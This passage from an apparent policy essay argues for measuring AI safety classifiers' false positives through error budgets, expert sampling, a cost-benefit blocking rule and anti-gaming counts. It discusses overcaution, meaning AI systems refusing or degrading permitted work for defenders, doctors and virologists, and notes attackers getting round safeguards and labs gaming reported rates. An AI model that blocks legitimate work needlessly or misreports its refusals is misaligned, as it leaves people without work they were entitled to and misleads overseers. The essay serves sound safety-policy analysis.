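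The obvious response to too many false positives is to block less, which adds risk, unlike Google's cautious option of stopping releases when an error budget is spent. Exceeding the limit on false positives should therefore never loosen the threshold automatically. A strict deadline would also be dangerous, since engineers who ran out of time might loosen the threshold instead of improving the classifier, much as the FDA's deadlines may have encouraged reviewers to cut their work short.

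Google Cloud (2018) warns that if developers keep working during a release freeze, their changes pile up, and a series of broken releases is almost inevitable when it ends. A safety team could likewise save up a month of new restrictions and introduce them together, and nobody could then tell which one was blocking harmless users. Google also describes slowing releases when the budget is nearly spent, which would probably suit an AI lab better than a complete stop.

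The budget doesn't show whether 0.1% is the right limit. A lab could set the limit at its current rate, as the NHS did when it based its call-back limit on what screening services were already achieving. That would at least prevent the rate from rising unnoticed. To justify the number, the lab would have to estimate the harm done by false positives and false negatives.

### How to count false positives

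The most reliable way to count false positives is to have experts read a random sample of blocked requests. Suppose the classifier blocked 8,000 requests in one week that looked like network defence. If experienced defenders read 400 of them and judged 240 harmless, the lab would estimate that 60% of the blocks, or 4,800, were false positives. The true figure could be about 400 higher or lower because of sampling error, so the sample is large enough to show that the lab exceeded its limit of 3,000.

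*Measuring Refusal Quality Without Rewarding Blanket Refusals*, an essay on testing AI models, recommends that reviewers judge borderline cases without knowing how the system under test decided them. The lab could mix in requests that the classifier allowed, so that reviewers can't assume every request was suspicious. The essay also recommends recording disagreements instead of forcing a verdict. If two defenders often disagree about the same type of request, the written rules are probably unclear, and retraining the classifier on them won't help.

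Only some affected users appeal or complain, so a lab can't estimate its false positive rate from these reports. They do arrive quickly, though. If complaints from programmers triple one afternoon, the lab should check what it changed that morning without waiting for the next expert review.

Testing a change on requests known to be harmless can reveal problems before it reaches users. The lab should run the test on the whole system, including the classifiers. To rule out a false positive rate above 0.1% with reasonable confidence, it would need to run about 3,000 prompts with none blocked. Ruling out a rate above 3% takes only about 100 prompts, again with none blocked, so the lab can use fairly small tests to check the professions with the most false positives. It has to keep replacing the prompts, or the classifiers may learn them.

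Payment companies also release a random share of suspicious payments. An AI lab could do this only where it can tolerate letting a harmful request through, such as requests to find weaknesses that older models can already find, and never for work on dangerous pathogens. A lab would also learn less from random release than a payment company does, because a cardholder will usually dispute a fraudulent payment within weeks, while the lab may never learn what someone did with an answer. It might learn something from the rest of the conversation, but a careful attacker would reveal little there.

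### When one miss could be catastrophic

The most serious objection to a false positive budget is that it makes no sense when a single miss could kill thousands of people. If a miss is a million times as bad as a false positive, then under Elkan's rule, a lab should block any request with more than about a one in a million chance of being harmful. The true ratio could be much higher. A catastrophe that costs $100 billion is 10 billion times as bad as a false positive that costs someone $10, so 10,000 wrongly blocked requests a week would matter very little by comparison.

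Reliability engineers accept a version of this argument. O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE* bases the error budget on the observation that 100% is the wrong reliability target for almost everything, with pacemakers and anti-lock brakes as exceptions. Safeguards against biological weapons may also be exceptions.

But Elkan's rule compares the consequences of blocking with those of answering, and a malicious person whose request the lab blocks can try something else. Let p be the probability that the person means to cause a catastrophe, H the cost of that catastrophe, and u the amount by which an answer raises the person's chance of success. The lab should then block when

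p > C_false / (C_false + u × H)

The table shows the result when H is a million times the cost of a false positive.

| How much an answer raises the chance of success | Block when the chance of malice is above |
|---|---|
| From 0% to 100% | 1 in 1 million |
| By 1 percentage point | about 1 in 10,000 |
| By 0.01 percentage points | about 1 in 100 |
| Not at all | never |

The value of u varies greatly between subjects. In June, the US government restricted Fable after Amazon researchers got it to write code demonstrating how to exploit a software weakness. Anthropic then tested eight other models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, and all of them could produce the same demonstration. For that behaviour u was close to zero, so blocking it on Fable prevented very little and made ordinary debugging harder.

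Anthropic found in its assessments that Fable could give a malicious user biology capabilities they could not find elsewhere. If that is right, u, the amount an answer raises that user's chance of success, is well above zero. Even if u were only one percentage point, a catastrophe 10 billion times as bad as a false positive would justify blocking an answer when the chance that the user is malicious is about 1 in 100 million. The objection is therefore largely right about the most dangerous biology, but it doesn't justify broadly blocking things that older models can already do.

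Under OpenAI's framework, if another company releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, provided that doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other company's. Without such conditions, each lab could justify weaker safeguards by pointing to the others. Anthropic's proposed scale for judging ways around a model's safeguards also accounts for how far the result goes beyond existing tools.

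False positives can cause security failures too. *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) reports that when the US government forced Fable off the market in June, about 100 cybersecurity leaders demanded that it reverse the decision. They argued that the ban disarmed defenders while a Chinese company, Zhipu AI, filled the gap with its GLM-5.2 model. OpenAI says in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that the world is in "a defender's window", a brief period in which AI could give defenders an advantage. If so, blocking a defender this year could leave a weakness open for an attacker next year. A false positive in network defence could then do far more harm than wasting a user's afternoon, so the threshold for blocking should be higher there.

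In *Further Meditations on the “Sorry Dave-idad, I’m afraid I can’t do that*, a LessWrong post, simeon_c (2026) proposes removing most cybersecurity safeguards but keeping the biology classifiers. simeon_c asks OpenAI and Anthropic to work out what share of recent serious cyberattacks used their models. If closed models account for more than half, simeon_c would remove the cybersecurity safeguards built into the models, arguing that sophisticated attackers are getting past them anyway.

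Labs should measure this, but the proposed test could give the wrong result. Suppose 1,000 attackers try closed models, the safeguards stop 940 of them, and 40 attackers use open models. The 60 who got through would make up 60% of the 100 attacks, so the safeguards would fail the test despite stopping 940 people. Some of the 40 might be blocked attackers who switched to open models. A better study would follow what blocked attackers did next, which a lab can rarely see.

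A lab that refuses to take any more risk can still count false positives. *Measuring Refusal Quality* recommends a hard limit on severe harm and a separate tolerance for false refusals. The executive would set the limit on severe harm, then ask for as few false positives as possible within it. If two biology classifiers catch the same share of dangerous requests but one blocks half as many doctors, the lab should use that one, however terrible a miss would be.

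### Whether commercial pressure is enough

AI labs already have a strong reason to avoid false positives, because customers who can't do their work may leave. On this view, a safety team needs protection from the sales department more than it needs another target. Anthropic reduced Fable's blocks in August, September and November without a public budget. In a lab where the safety team already loses most arguments, a weekly count of its mistakes could become another reason to overrule it.

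Revenue is a poor measure of false positives, though. Suppose a lab earns $1 million a month from a software company and $20 a month from each of 500 biology students. If false positives drove away every student, the lab would lose $10,000 a month, the same as giving the software company a 1% discount. Losing a student on a free plan might save the lab money. And if people keep their subscriptions after a false positive, revenue doesn't change.

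Public complaints also favour well-known people. When Fable launched, TechCrunch covered complaints from Valentina Palmiotti, a prominent researcher at IBM's X-Force security group, who said Fable refused even to read a blog post, and from the security veteran Matt Suiche. A Ukrainian news site picked up the story (Сизов, 2026, *Дослідники з кібербезпеки незадоволені обмеженнями у Fable від Anthropic*). A student with the same problem would probably not get a reply even on a forum.

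Users sometimes pay for false positives. Anthropic bills for requests that its biology, distillation and AI development classifiers block before the model produces any output, and charges separately for the fallback model's answer. It says the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and that it chose the categories with the lowest false positive rates. It doesn't charge for requests its other classifiers block at that stage. The policy may well deter attackers, but it also weakens the company's financial reason to fix false positives in biology.

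Commercial pressure also discourages correct blocks. A criminal who uses a model to write malicious software pays the same price as everyone else, so a lab that looked only at revenue would want to block fewer dangerous requests as well as fewer harmless ones. A count of false positives separates mistaken blocks from correct ones. With that count, the safety team could respond to a large customer's complaint by showing that experts had read a sample of the customer's blocked requests and found most of them dangerous, rather than only saying that it was being careful.

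A false-positive budget could still weaken a safety team if the lab had no hard limit on severe harm. The lab should set that limit first and give someone the authority to enforce it. It should also avoid paying bonuses for a low false-positive count, because the easiest way to earn one would be to block less.

### How a lab could cheat

A lab can meet a false positive budget by changing which requests it calls harmless, without helping anyone. In the invented example, network defenders had 4,800 harmless requests blocked, against a limit of 3,000. If the lab reclassified 2,000 of those requests as "dual-use" (usable for good or bad purposes), the count would fall to 2,800, but the same people would still be blocked.

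A lab's false positive rate depends on which blocks it labels as mistakes. Anthropic says on its help page that its biology classifier has one of the company's lowest false positive rates, but also that it doesn't recommend Fable for professional biology research. The rate excludes blocks that Anthropic intends, and Anthropic treats virology, toxicology and drug design as dual-use. A virologist working on a vaccine could therefore have every request blocked without raising the rate. Anthropic has been open about these categories and has good reasons for caution, so this isn't evidence of cheating, but a lab that wanted to cheat could lower its reported rate by labeling more of its blocks as intended.

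Under Thurgood's policy, a team that appeared to stay within its error budget because it miscategorized errors must respond as if it had exceeded the budget. An AI lab could add a second count of every legitimate user its safeguards blocked, including those it meant to block. Calling a request dual-use would then remove it from the first count but not the second. When the lab changes its definitions, it could also apply the old and new ones to the same sample and publish both results.

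A lab could also exploit growth in total requests to stay within its false-positive budget. If AI agents sent another 10 million trivial requests a week, a budget of 0.1% would double to 20,000 false positives, and the lab could block twice as many people without exceeding it. Setting separate limits for each kind of work and counting the people affected as well as the requests would make this harder. A lab could also replace blocks with deliberately weakened answers, as Anthropic briefly did for AI researchers in June, so the budget should include fallbacks and weakened answers as well as refusals.

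If the product team had a say in the labels, it could cheat in the other direction by calling doubtful requests harmless until the budget for false positives ran out, and then demanding a looser threshold. The experts who label the sample should work for neither team, and the outside auditor should relabel some of their cases without seeing the original labels.
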